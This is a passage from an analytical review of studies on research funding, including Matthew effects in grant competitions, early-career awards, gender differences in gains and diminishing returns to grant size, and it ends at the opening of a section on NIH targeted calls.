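The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), where Traag works, overstates the results in its announcement, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, which reports evidence of the effect across all funders and countries. Near the funding line, the Canadian health funder's losers did better than its winners, and for most funders the difference could be due to chance. Among all Austrian applicants, not just those near the line, 23 percent of early losers won later funding, compared with 16 percent of early winners.

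The differences may depend on how funders treat applicants after the decision. Traag and colleagues point out that the Luxembourg fund encourages follow-up applications, while the Canadian health funder offers bridge grants to highly ranked applicants who miss out. The Dutch scheme has a clear progression from one grant to the next, which may make the first award unusually important there. These explanations are plausible, but there are too few funders to test them properly.

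Traag and colleagues also built a statistical model of all the applications, which estimated each applicant's underlying quality from citations and review scores. For an applicant of average quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36 percent after a win and 29 percent after a loss. Earlier winners did not get better review scores. If anything, their scores were slightly lower, although this varied with the model's assumptions and between funders. So the advantage at these funders came mainly from applying again. In the Netherlands, winners also did better once they had applied, but the model provides no evidence that reviewers elsewhere favour them in the same way.

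Traag and colleagues also found an apparent benefit of early failure when they compared near misses and narrow winners who had reapplied five years later. Papers that the near misses published between the two applications drew 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for the winners' papers. But when the comparison included everyone near the funding line, whether or not they reapplied, citations after the first decision were about the same in both groups. If failure made people better researchers, the near misses should have had somewhat more citations in this comparison too, though people who gave up research could have diluted the effect.

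Other results also point towards selection. Among those who reapplied, near misses already had slightly higher citation rates before their first application, at 4.79 times the field average against 4.24, although this could be chance. Individually, only the Austrian funder showed a statistically significant benefit from failure, and one of the study's public reviewers concluded that this funder was responsible for the pooled result. Traag and colleagues found no benefit at any funder when they looked at people who reapplied after ten years instead of five.

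Their model was inconclusive. It estimated that winning raised later citations, but the estimate turned negative when they assumed a closer link between citations and quality. The six funders also did not include the NIH, so failure may still have helped the junior R01 applicants. But selective reapplication is the simpler explanation, and there is little reason to expect rejection to improve researchers' work in general.

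### New research or a transfer

Early awards most clearly affect later funding and, in the Netherlands, careers. An effect on publications is much harder to find. Whether the later funding is a benefit depends on how it would otherwise have been spent.

In the Dutch scheme, the later funding that Veni winners gained would otherwise mostly have gone to other researchers. Gerritsen and colleagues note that the annual budget determines how many proposals NWO can fund. In their data, NWO made between 82 and 180 Veni awards a year from 2002 to 2007, and between 75 and 85 Vidi awards. A larger group of Veni winners would therefore have faced more competition for about the same number of Vidis. Erasmus Magazine's *NWO survey on talent grants causes unrest among young researchers* (2022) quotes an NWO memorandum saying that in later years the number of potential applicants rose greatly but the number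 of grants on offer stayed the same.

At the Dutch rates, 100 narrow winners would win 26 mid-career grants and 100 near misses would win 10, for a total of 36. If the two groups had applied equally often and done equally well, each would have won 18. On that assumption, the Veni decision moves eight grants from the near misses to the narrow winners without adding any. In practice, some of the winners' extra grants would otherwise have gone to applicants outside both groups, but the total number of mid-career grants awarded would still be the same.

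Gerritsen and colleagues warn that winners may also displace others from jobs, because the Netherlands has a fairly fixed number of academic posts. Displacement would make the measured effect on careers larger than the winner's own gain. Suppose that a narrow winner and a near miss would each have had a 23.5 percent chance of a professorship if the Veni had not existed. If the award raises the winner's chance to 28 percent and lowers the near miss's to 19 percent, the measured difference is 9 percentage points, although the winner has gained only 4.5 and the near miss has lost the other 4.5.

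Even part of the Veni was a transfer, because until 2009 the host institution had to pay a third of the cost with money it could have spent on other researchers. ERC grants are a partial exception. An ERC grant to a Dutch researcher brings in money from outside the country, although it is still a transfer within European science.

A transfer could raise total output if early winners used the money better than the people they displaced. The Dutch data give little reason to expect this, since winning did not visibly improve the winners' research. The transfer could also lower output, because good researchers who narrowly missed an early grant may never enter the next competition. Bol and colleagues suggest an inexpensive remedy, telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came. Traag and colleagues advise funders to encourage promising applicants who narrowly missed out to try again.

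A transfer can be a gain for a funder that cares about one subject. Suppose an alignment funder gives €250,000 to someone who has just finished a doctorate, and the award later helps her win €180,000 from a general science agency, as in the Netherlands. If she spends all of it on alignment and the €180,000 would otherwise have gone to another field, alignment receives €430,000, which is 72 percent more than the first funder gave. The calculation fails if she changes subject, or if the €180,000 would otherwise have gone to another alignment researcher. None of these studies recorded whether winners kept working on the topic of their first grant. A grant to an established professor would probably bring in less additional money, because the professor's earlier awards already help in applications to other funders.

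## Early-career awards and research output: Britain, Singapore and US graduate fellowships

Winning a Dutch Veni grant led to more funding later but had no visible effect on publications. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) reports the same two results for awards from the Medical Research Council (MRC), Britain's largest public funder of medical research. Studies of a very generous fellowship in Singapore and of US fellowships for new graduate students report gains in output, but the evidence for these gains is weaker than the studies' abstracts suggest.

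### First awards in British medicine

The MRC study covers people who applied between 2006 and 2016 for a first grant as principal investigator, the person in charge of a funded project. All had doctorates, and their average age was about 37, so they were further along in their careers than the NIH's postdoctoral fellows. Of 2,030 applicants, 859 reached the board that made the final decision, and the board funded 408.

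The MRC's review scores were incomplete, so Stavropoulou and Viney could not compare applicants on either side of a cutoff. Instead, they weighted the losers to resemble the winners, giving each loser a weight of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the estimated chance of winning. A loser with an 80 percent chance gets a weight of 4, and one with a 20 percent chance gets a weight of 0.25. This method estimates the award's effect on the average winner, rather than on those who barely won.

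The characteristics included age, sex, institution, clinical background, and earlier papers, citations and funding. Winners and losers had similar publication records even before weighting, but winners were younger and had about twice the odds of having held research funding. The weights do not account for the board's opinion of the proposals, so some selection bias may remain.

The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much researchers differ from one another. Asterisks mark results that are significant at the 5 percent level.

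| Outcome after applying | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| Citations per year | 0.03 | 0.26* | −0.04 |
| Citations relative to the field | −0.02 | 0.27* | −0.13 |
| Research income, all grants | 0.60* | 0.73* | 0.55* |
| Research income as principal investigator | 1.23* | 1.33* | 1.19* |

Stavropoulou and Viney call the gain in income a Matthew effect. They do not say whether the income includes the MRC award itself. If it does, part of the gain is automatic. A simple comparison at Harvard had a similar result. According to *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program*, 72 percent of the winners who stayed in clinical research later won NIH funding, against 58 percent of the losers, but winners published 2.9 papers a year and losers 2.8.

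The estimate of zero effect on papers is imprecise. With 814 people, the margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations either way. Among the young Dutch researchers, five-year paper counts had a standard deviation of 12. If MRC applicants varied as much, the award could have added up to 1.7 papers in five years, about twice the estimated gain from an NIH fellowship.

### The 45 losers who won elsewhere

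The 814 people in the comparison are the 408 winners and 406 of the 451 losing finalists. The other 45 had won an early-career award from another funder, such as the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, so Stavropoulou and Viney left them out.

This exclusion favours the winners. It removes the losers who attracted other funders, who were presumably strong, but keeps the MRC winners who could have done the same. Suppose 100 winners and 100 losers are equally able as groups and the award doesn't affect their output. In each group, 10 people could attract another funder and write 15 papers each, while the other 90 write 10 each. The winners average 10.5 papers. Excluding the 10 strongest losers lowers the losers' average to 10, so the award appears to add half a paper per person.

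A bias in this direction makes the lack of any gain in papers more convincing. It also slightly inflates the gain in income. The 45 excluded applicants were a tenth of the losers, so if they went on to raise as much money as the winners, including them would shrink the income gap by about a tenth. The exclusion is also unlikely to explain the women's higher citations. If a tenth of the losing women were left out, their citations would have had to average about 2.6 standard deviations above those of the other losing women to account for a gap of 0.26 standard deviations.

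Leaving these people out also moves the estimate from the effect of winning this award towards the effect of having any such award, which should be larger. The number of papers still did not rise, so rival fellowships cannot have hidden the effect. But unsuccessful applicants may have had university salaries or jobs on colleagues' grants, which a search for early-career awards would not find.

### Two results from Singapore

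Singapore's National Research Foundation Fellowship pays up to 3 million Singapore dollars, or about US$2.2 million, over five years. Applicants can come from any country but must take a full-time post in Singapore. The foundation interviews fewer than a fifth of applicants and funds about half of those it interviews.

*The Effect of Early-Career "Star" Scientist Funding Programs* (Khor, Ko and Theseira, 2016) compared the fellowship's winning and losing finalists. Winners published about 10 percent more two to three years after the award, and over 20 percent more after four to five years. But the increase came from papers written with their former doctoral or postdoctoral supervisors. The fellowship's panel looks for people who will do independent, high-impact research, yet winners did not publish significantly more independent work, and there was no evidence that their papers drew more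 citations.

Two years later, Khor, Ko and Theseira (2018), in *Using Grant Competition Finalists to Estimate the Effect of Large Research Grants*, found almost the reverse when they compared 67 winners and 46 losers from 2007 to 2012. Over the four years after the decision, winners published about 38 papers each and losers about 39. The winners' papers now averaged 45 citations each, against 33 for the losers, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. They concluded that the winners did significantly more impactful research, and suggested that they found an effect where the Dutch study had not because the Singapore grants were much larger.

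The citation result is too fragile to support that. One winner's papers averaged 375 citations. Without that person, the winners' average would be about 40 and their lead over the losers would fall from 11.7 citations to 6.7. Winners were already 3.6 citations ahead when they applied. The comparison also makes no adjustment for discipline, although life scientists and physicists were over-represented among the winners, and chemists and engineers among the losers. Khor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe the evidence as preliminary.

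The earlier result on papers may be more reliable, but the abstract gives no margins of error. It reports that losing finalists generally received substantial funding elsewhere, so the study measures the effect of a very large grant compared with a more ordinary one.

Even on the favourable figures, the Singapore fellowship is expensive per extra paper. Unsuccessful applicants published about ten papers a year, so an increase of 10 percent in the second and third years and 20 percent in the fourth and fifth would be about six extra papers. For a full-sized award, that is 2.7 extra papers per million US dollars, compared with about 7 for an NIH fellowship. On the 2018 figures, the Singapore fellowship added no papers.

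### US graduate students

The NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship supports students for three years from the start of their graduate training. The agency publishes the names of the runners-up, who receive an "honorable mention", so researchers can follow people who nearly won.

*Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) compared 1,836 fellowship winners with 1,842 runners-up from 1995 to 2005, matched on field, type of university, sex, year and whether they had already published. Winners were 2.5 percentage points more likely to finish their doctorates and 4.3 points more likely to start their careers in an academic research job. They were no more likely to start in a tenure-track post, the usual route to a permanent professorship in the United States. Their papers drew about 4.5 more citations each, on an average of 32.

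The study's main measure of publications is hard to interpret. As Graddy-Reed and colleagues describe it, they divided each student's number of papers by the total number of authors on those papers. A student with 5 four-author papers scores 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, and a student with 10 such papers gets the same score (10 ÷ 40). The fellowship raised this score by 0.029 on an average of 0.26, which could mean that more students published something or that they worked in smaller teams.

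A plain count of papers is more useful, and by that measure the estimated gain is 0.6 papers (standard error 0.09). This is the gap between the running totals of winners and runners-up, averaged over the ten years after the award. If the gap grew steadily from zero, it would have reached about 1.1 papers by the tenth year. Runners-up averaged 4.6 papers over the 16 years of data, so the gain is large in percentage terms.

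The evidence does not support Graddy-Reed and colleagues' inference that average students account for the fellowship's gain in publications. They base it on finding no increase among the most productive tenth of students, but their score barely rises when someone who already publishes a lot publishes more. They also defined the top tenth by publications over the whole period, most of which came after the award. About 12 percent of winners were in that group, compared with 7 percent of runners-up. If the fellowship helped put winners there, comparing them with runners-up within the group would hide its effect.

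*The Effect of R&D Investment on Graduate Student Productivity* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and Ross, 2018), an earlier study of only the life sciences, found that a $91,000 fellowship had a limited positive effect, which came from students who had not published before they applied. The gain was about two thirds of a paper after ten years. This seems to support the idea that the least established researchers gain most. But the NSF's reviewers had research statements and reference letters that are not in the data, so selection could exaggerate the effect for these students, as it could for the junior economists in Arora and Gambardella's study.

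Students who did not win the fellowship had little chance of a comparable one. Among 562 students in the life science sample, only one obtained other competitive funding from the NIH. Most worked as paid research or teaching assistants. The fellowship therefore mainly gives students time they would otherwise spend working as assistants, and it frees assistantship money that a professor can spend on another student.

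### Women and men

In the MRC study, only women had more citations after winning. If citations followed a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would put the average winner ahead of about 60 percent of comparable applicants who lost. The university's press release, Wigmore's *Early career funding improves scientific influence and citations for women*, opens by saying that early funding has a bigger impact on women than on men.

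Stavropoulou and Viney did not test that claim directly. A significant result for women and an insignificant one for men do not establish that the effects differ. Their estimates and standard errors allow a rough test. If the award had the same effect on both sexes, a difference in citations as large as the one they found would occur about one time in 12. For citations relative to the field, the figure is about one in 22. The analysis covers only 264 women and 395 men. The citation measures also overlap, so they are not independent confirmations.

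To explain the result, Stavropoulou and Viney drew on interviews with 51 award holders, five of them from a similar British scheme. Fourteen of the 24 women had taken maternity leave during their award, while none of the 27 men mentioned a career break for family reasons. Women valued the award's maternity policies and the time it protected for research, and some described mentoring or leadership programmes for women. Stavropoulou and Viney suggest that this extra support may partly explain why women benefited more.

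That is plausible, but they interviewed no unsuccessful applicants, who may have had similar leave and mentoring from their universities. Protected time should also have raised the number of papers, but women did not clearly publish more.

Studies of US graduate fellowships suggest the opposite. *Gender discrepancies in publication productivity of high-performing life science graduate students* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and Eyer, 2019) found a large positive effect on men's publications and no evidence of an effect on women's. In a preliminary version, *The Matilda Effect* (Lanahan and Graddy-Reed, 2017) estimated that female winners published 1.7 fewer papers than male winners over ten years, and no more than female runners-up. *Funding for the Future* (Graddy-Reed and Lanahan, 2018) describes the effect for women in the life sciences as near zero.

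The difference between women's and men's gains can reverse within one programme. In *A Double Bind*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 12,945 social scientists at all career stages who won NSF grants. Women's publications rose by 93 percent after funding and men's by 63 percent. In topics where women held an unusually large share of the grants, however, women's output rose by 44 percent and men's by 111 percent. The study compared people already funded with people who would win a grant later. The increases are much larger than those in most studies comparing winners with losers, so they probably include growth that would have happened anyway.

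The British and American results may conflict because the British applicants were more than a decade older than typical new graduate students and more likely to be having children, which would make maternity support matter more. Field is a less likely explanation, since both studies concern biology and medicine. The results also don't conflict on the same outcome, because the British gain was in citations and the American gain was in papers. Together, the studies give a funder no good reason to expect more output from one sex than from the other.

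### Stage, size, field or method

On publications, the early-career studies may disagree less than they seem to.

| Award | Recipients | Cost | Estimated extra papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US graduate fellowship | New graduate students | $91,000 | 0.6 to 1.1 within ten years |
| NIH fellowship | Postdoctoral researchers | $120,000 | 0.9 in five years |
| MRC first award | Researchers starting a group | Varies | None, but perhaps up to 1.7 in five years |
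| Singapore fellowship | About four years past the doctorate | Up to $2.2 million | None in four years, or about 6 in five |

A true gain of about one paper would be consistent with the first three rows and with the Dutch Rubicon estimate. A gain of that size would be easy to detect among students who publish a handful of papers in a decade, but almost impossible to detect among Singapore finalists who publish ten a year. Differences in precision could therefore explain much of the apparent disagreement between the studies.

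Award size explains little by itself. The two smallest awards show the clearest gains, while ERC Starting Grants, which are nearly as large as the Singapore fellowship, had no clear effect at the cutoff. But the largest awards also go to people with the best chances of finding money elsewhere, so these studies cannot separate the effect of a larger grant from that of better fallback funding. Career stage is correlated with both, since graduate students receive small awards and have few other funders.

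Field does not fully explain the differences either, because the NIH fellowship and the MRC awards both support biomedical research, and method probably matters more. None of the studies of MRC awards, Singapore finalists and US graduate students compares applicants on either side of a funding cutoff, so part of the graduate students' gain may reflect how they were selected rather than the funding itself. The MRC result is harder to dismiss because the likely biases would have made the awards appear to increase the number of papers, yet the study found no increase.

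An award's cost matters as much as the recipient's age in judging whether early-career researchers gain more. A graduate fellowship may yield as many papers per dollar as an NIH fellowship, but early-career awards lose most of that advantage when they also have to pay for the laboratory. The Singapore fellowship costs more than an R01, and its return in papers per dollar could be several times higher or zero, depending on which of the two analyses is right.

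## How much more do researchers produce when they already hold grants

Researchers at the same career stage can hold very different amounts of grant money, and some junior researchers hold more than senior ones. The studies of NIH, NSF and ERC awards sorted people mainly by career stage, so they cannot separate the effect of seniority from that of being well funded. Jacob and Lefgren suggested that an R01 may add little because most applicants already had plenty of money. Testing this requires comparing researchers by how much money they hold, whatever their career stage.

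### Output and grant size in Canada

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 university researchers who received grants in 2002 from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), which funds most university scientists in Canada. These grants pay for students, supplies and fieldwork. Fortin and Currie added up each researcher's NSERC funding over four years and counted their papers from 2003 to 2006.

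Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, studied 12,720 researchers at Québec's universities in every field except the arts and humanities. They compared each researcher's yearly grant funding from 1998 to 2012 with their yearly output from 2000 to 2013. About a fifth of the researchers had no grants. In each field, a fifth to a quarter of researchers held 80 percent of the money.

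Both teams fitted the same kind of curve:

output = a × funding^b

The exponent b is the elasticity. If b is 1, output is proportional to funding. If b is below 1, researchers with twice the money publish less than twice as much.

| Field | Researchers | b for papers |
|---|---|---|
| Animal biology, Canada | 126 | 0.40 |
| Chemistry, Canada | 109 | 0.84 |
| Ecology and evolution, Canada | 139 | 0.39 |
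| Health, Québec | 4,742 | 0.25 |
| Natural sciences and engineering, Québec | 3,142 | 0.32 |
| Social sciences, Québec | 4,836 | 0.19 |

When b is 0.40, a researcher with twice the money publishes about 32 percent more. Both teams concluded that funders would get more research by giving smaller grants to more people. NSERC seems to have done the opposite. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (Parhizkari and Ghiasi, 2026) reports that NSERC's total funding has grown while the number of projects it funds has fallen, especially since 2017.

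Grant size predicted output poorly, explaining at most 28 percent of the variation among the researchers Fortin and Currie studied. This variation favours splitting money between researchers if a funder wants outstanding papers, because funding two people gives it two chances of finding someone exceptional. Fortin and Currie calculated that the best paper by one researcher with a large grant drew 14 percent fewer citations, on average, than the best paper by a random pair who each had half as much money. The pair also wrote 20 percent more highly cited papers.

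The slopes are less certain than these conclusions suggest. The chemistry slope of 0.84 is not clearly below 1, and neither are any of Fortin and Currie's slopes for citations, which range from 0.73 to 1.14. They also saw signs of a threshold, at roughly C$16,000 to C$25,000 a year, below which researchers with larger grants did not produce more. Above it, the slope for papers was 0.98 in animal biology and 1.12 in chemistry, so papers rose about in proportion to money. Fortin and Currie placed the thresholds by eye, so these two slopes are uncertain too, but they do not fit the pair's statement that small grants remain the better strategy above the threshold.

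The Québec results depend heavily on a few people. When Mongeon and colleagues removed statistical outliers, b for papers rose to 0.40 in health, 0.64 in the social sciences and 0.92 in the natural sciences and engineering, where they removed only 60 of 3,142 researchers. The standard errors also grew at least fourfold, although dropping so few people should hardly affect precision. Something else may have changed between the two analyses, perhaps how they treated researchers without grants, since zero has no logarithm.

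Many of the outliers were the best-funded people in their fields. The top 20 in health had 27 times as much money as the rest and published 6 times as much as the average researcher. In the natural sciences and engineering, the top 20 had 40 times the money and 5 times the papers, and in the social sciences 32 times the money and 19 times the papers. Mongeon and colleagues found that most of these people were older researchers with important administrative jobs, including many deans and heads of department. They may have put their names on applications for money that colleagues then spent. Because the study divided each grant equally among the applicants, a dean who did none of the research would seem to produce very little for the money.

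### Output per dollar and the next dollar

As an invented example, suppose that a curve like this described cause and effect, that b were 0.4, and that $100,000 over four years went with 8 papers.

| Funding over four years | Papers | Papers per $100,000 | Papers added by the next $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.31 |
| $200,000 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 0.21 |
| $400,000 | 13.9 | 3.5 | 0.14 |
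| $800,000 | 18.4 | 2.3 | 0.09 |

Papers per $100,000 fall by more than two thirds from the top row to the bottom, but more money always increases output. At every funding level, the next dollar produces about 40 percent as much as the average dollar before it. Moving $10,000 from the best-funded researcher to the worst-funded would reduce the first researcher's output by 0.09 papers and increase the second's by 0.31.

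Output per dollar can also fall steeply even if each extra grant dollar adds the same number of papers, because professors publish some papers on their salaries alone. Suppose everyone writes 6 papers in four years without a grant and 2 more for each $100,000. A researcher with $100,000 then writes 8 papers, and one with $800,000 writes 22. Papers per $100,000 fall from 8 to 2.75, although the last $100,000 added as many papers as the first. If the Canadian teams fitted their curve to these two researchers, they would get a slope (b) of 0.49, so a slope below 1 does not prove that returns diminish.

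Other funding can distort the slope in the same way, even if everyone has the same amount of it. The 6 papers in the example could just as well come from another grant that everyone holds, and large NSERC grants would then look less productive than they are. This contradicts Fortin and Currie's argument that other funding, on which they had incomplete data, could change their conclusions only if people with small NSERC grants were more successful elsewhere than people with large ones.

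### Different people at each point on the curve

These curves compare different people, but a funder that moves money also needs to know how the same person's output would change. Able researchers win more money and would publish more even without the extra funding. In the table, the researcher with $800,000 writes about 10 more papers than the one with $100,000. If the better-funded researcher would have written 14 papers on $100,000, the other $700,000 added only about 4.

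Differences in research costs have the opposite effect. A biologist who keeps mice needs more money per paper than one who works with existing data, so comparing the two makes large grants look wasteful. If the first biologist lost half her grant, she might have to close the mouse colony and lose far more papers than the curve predicts.

Fortin and Currie avoided some of these problems by following the same researchers into a second four-year period. Those whose grants had grown did not, on average, increase their output. This comparison is their best evidence that extra money adds little, because a researcher's ability and field change slowly. It could still miss a gain if NSERC raised people's grants after an unusually good spell, because their output might have fallen more without the extra money.

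They also found that researchers who held a second grant from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, usually a much larger one, were not significantly more productive than those with NSERC money alone. They concluded that it is unproductive to let researchers hold grants from both councils. That conclusion is too strong, because health research may cost more per paper, and with little more than a hundred researchers in each field, a worthwhile gain could easily fail to reach statistical significance. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* also points out that some large grants pay for shared facilities that small ones could not.

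### The NIH's search for a limit

Fortin and Currie cite Berg (2010), who found that the output of NIH-funded researchers stopped rising once their funding exceeded about $700,000 a year. Fortin and Currie saw no such plateau in Canada, but NSERC grants were all far below that level.

*The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* describes two further analyses from within the NIH, which estimated the publications and citation impact that each additional dollar produced for researchers with different amounts of support. The article presents them as evidence of a "sweet spot" for funding per researcher. Such limits are easy to misread because one analysis used direct costs and the other used total costs, which include universities' overheads. A dollar of direct costs corresponds to about $1.50 in total costs, so a limit of $700,000 in direct costs would be about $1.05 million in total costs.

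The NIH has partly acted on such concerns. Mongeon and colleagues report that it began special reviews of applicants who already held more than $1 million. *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding* reports that in 2017 the agency considered capping the support any one researcher could hold.

These analyses have the same weakness as the Canadian ones, since better-funded researchers also differ in other ways. The estimates also vary considerably. Mongeon and colleagues cite a study of 720 American bioscientists by Nag and colleagues, in which a 10 percent larger laboratory budget was associated with 7.5 percent more articles. That is a much higher return than the full-sample Québec figures imply.

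More recent data on NIH laboratories also suggest that returns diminish slowly. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) gives average funding and output for laboratories that had just renewed an R01. Laboratories with only one R01 published about 9.8 papers a year on $0.50 million of NIH money, or about 20 papers per million dollars. Those with several published about 19.3 on $1.16 million, or about 17 per million. The difference between the groups is about 14 papers per additional million dollars, which would be the return on the extra money if the laboratories were otherwise alike. They probably weren't, because stronger researchers are more likely to win a second R01.

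### When a renewal arrives late

Tham and colleagues collected these data to find out what happens to the people in a laboratory when its funding is interrupted. An R01 usually lasts four or five years, and then its holder has to apply to renew it. Even a successful renewal can come late, because Congress has not passed a budget or the first application failed and the researcher had to resubmit. About a fifth of the renewals came after a funding gap of more than 30 days, and half of those gaps lasted 88 days or more.

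The delays allow a test of fallback funding, because only some of the affected laboratories had another R01. Tham and colleagues used tax records to follow about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with one R01 and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with several. They compared changes in people's employment after late and on-time renewals. A companion study, *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023), used universities' accounts to track the laboratories' spending.

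| Change after a late renewal | One R01 | Several R01s |
|---|---|---|
| People paid from the laboratory's NIH grants, one month after expiry | −87% | −22% |
| Chance of having no US earnings in a given year | +3.0 points | −0.9 points |
| Earnings of people who stayed employed in the US | −20% | −6% |

When a renewal was late, laboratories with several R01s could pay most of their staff from another grant. Their staff were no more likely to drop out of US employment, and the small fall in earnings was significant only at the 10 percent level. In laboratories with one R01, the share of staff who dropped out rose by 3.0 percentage points, which was large compared with the 8-point rise over five years when renewals came on time.

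The people who left were mainly trainees. Among doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in laboratories with one R01, the chance of having no US earnings rose by 6.1 percentage points. For faculty it rose by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Tham and colleagues used the 2020 census to estimate that about 70 percent of the extra trainees without US earnings had left the country. Few of them seem to have continued in science elsewhere, since almost all of the increase was among trainees who were not publishing.

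Each resubmission of a renewal application raised the chance of a funding gap by 12 percentage points, so the affected projects may have been weaker. But the results held when Tham and colleagues adjusted for the number of resubmissions, and the affected laboratories with one R01 had published more than the others beforehand. If weak projects explained the departures, people should also have left the affected laboratories with several R01s, but they did not.

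Tham detected no effect on publications in either kind of laboratory. The estimates were a rise of 0.2 percent with one R01 and a fall of 1.6 percent with several, each with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Tham suggests that researchers may have used the funding gap to write up earlier work, or that universities covered part of the shortfall. A study that counted only the laboratory head's papers would have missed the damage to the trainees' careers.

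This is good evidence that other grants protect a laboratory from a temporary loss of money. It supports giving some researchers a second grant, since those with only one had the most to lose from a delay. A fourth or fifth grant would presumably add much less protection. The evidence does not show how much a laboratory would gain from an additional grant, because every laboratory in the sample eventually got its renewal.

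### What salary professors would give up

Another approach is to ask researchers what more funding would be worth to them. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey of 4,003 professors at major US research institutions. In one question, professors gave the lowest salary they would accept over the next five years in exchange for $1 million in unrestricted research funding. Other questions involved $250,000 or a change in their administrative duties.

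Bertolotti and colleagues explain the idea with a simple model of a producer, who could be a researcher. She turns X units of a resource into αX units of output, where α is her productivity, and each unit of output is worth p to her. Obtaining the resource costs her X^c, where c is greater than 1, so each further unit is harder to get than the last. She chooses X to make this as large as possible:

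pαX − X^c

Now someone offers her one more unit directly, for a payment W. If she accepts, she has:

pα(X + 1) − X^c − W

The additional unit is worth pα to her, whatever X is, so the offer does not change how much she tries to obtain in the usual way. The most she would pay is therefore:

W = pα, which means that α = W ÷ p

Her answer reveals how productive she believes she is, and nobody has to measure her output.

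Suppose professors A and B both earn $160,000 and value research output equally. For $1 million in research money, A would accept a salary of $140,000 for five years and B would accept $155,000. A would therefore give up $100,000, or 10 cents per research dollar, which was the median in the survey, while B would give up $25,000, or 2.5 cents. In the simple model, A believes she is four times as productive as B believes he is.

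Real professors are also short of time, so the full model makes output depend on both:

output = α × funding^γ × research time^(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.4, doubling money alone raises output by 32 percent, as in the earlier example, while doubling both money and time doubles output. Returns to money diminish in this model because a professor's time is limited. The model also includes salary, fundraising time and administrative duties, and it lets preferences vary with people's recorded characteristics.

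These beliefs imply that a professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th percentile in the same broad field. After adjusting for other recorded differences, Bertolotti and colleagues put the ratio at about 30, which they regard as a plausible upper bound. Comparable ratios for manufacturing firms are usually between 1.5 and 5, but citations among the surveyed professors varied about as widely as the unadjusted productivity estimates, with a ratio of 56.

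### Who has too much and who has too little

Bertolotti and colleagues then calculated how to divide the existing money and administrative duties within each broad field to produce the most research. Professors who would receive larger budgets under this plan tended to have larger budgets already. But a professor's actual budget differed from the plan's by an average of about $70,000 a year, nearly half the average budget of $147,000.

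Professors with strong records tended to have more money and research time than the model justified. Those whose record of grants, publications or citations was one standard deviation higher had about 5 to 10 percent too much, which would be roughly $7,000 to $15,000 a year for an average budget. Bertolotti and colleagues interpret this as a Matthew effect, and it supports the view that funders give somewhat too much to people who already have grants.

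They also found that recorded traits are a poor guide to who is short of money. The model's recommended budgets account for 65 percent of the variation in actual budgets. Adding academic rank, tenure and other job details leaves the figure at 65 percent, and adding everything else recorded about the professors raises it only to 69 percent. Women had about $8,000 to $12,000 a year less than comparable men, but sex also explained little of the overall mismatch between recommended and actual budgets. A funder that moved money from full professors to assistant professors would therefore often take it from people who needed more and give it to people who already had enough.

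The best allocation would reallocate about a quarter of all research money but leave funding about as unequal as it is now, because researchers' productivity differs so much. This conflicts with the Canadian teams' advice to spread money more evenly.

Suppose two researchers share $1 million, and each one's output is α times the square root of her funding in millions of dollars. Researcher C has an α of 1 and researcher D has an α of 3. Equal shares would produce 2.83 units in total. The best split gives $100,000 to C and $900,000 to D and produces 3.16 units, even though returns diminish for both. Diminishing returns favour equal grants only if the researchers are about equally productive or the funder cannot tell who is better.

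At the best split, C and D also produce the same amount per dollar. If the top 20 researchers in Québec really produced much less per dollar than their colleagues, some of them probably had too much funding. The money might still do more good in large grants to better-chosen people than in small grants to everyone.

### Beliefs about hypothetical money

None of the professors had to give up any salary, so they might have chosen differently if the offer had been real. To check for careless answers, Bertolotti and colleagues also asked the professors what they would pay for fast internet at home, which should have nothing to do with their research. Those answers were only weakly related to the ones about research. This test would detect a general tendency to name high or low prices, but not wishful thinking about research in particular.

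The method measures confidence as well as ability. If two professors are equally productive but one thinks twice as highly of her own work, the model counts her as more productive and gives her more money. A professor who cares more about research, or less about salary, can also look more productive. Adjusting for recorded characteristics removes only part of this problem. The survey also asked only what professors would give up to gain research money, but the best allocation would take money away from many of them.

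Only 3.3 percent of the professors who received an invitation completed the survey. Respondents had publication and grant records similar to those of non-respondents, and Bertolotti and colleagues found little sign that willingness to pay affected who took part. The low response rate is therefore less of a concern than the survey's reliance on beliefs.

The finding about strong records is especially vulnerable to errors in those beliefs. Suppose two professors rate themselves equally, but one is better and has published more. A funder that recognised this and gave her more money would be right, but the model would count the difference as overfunding. Bertolotti and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish bias among funders from a mistake in their model. The gap is only 5 to 10 percent, so such mistakes could explain all of it.

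The survey covered only professors, so its result on rank helps compare assistant professors with full professors but doesn't show whether doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers would gain more than either.

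## What it takes to change a scientist's subject: targeted calls at the NIH

The NIH uses requests for applications (RFAs) to try to change what researchers work on. Each RFA sets aside money for a fairly narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse. Jacob and Lefgren left RFAs out of their study of NIH grants.

Myers (2020), *The Elasticity of Science*, used the NIH's targeted calls, known as requests for applications (RFAs), to estimate how much money it takes to make a scientist change subject, and concluded that even a small change is expensive. The data run from 2002 to 2009, according to *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019), which summarizes an early draft of the paper.

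### Measuring the distance to a call

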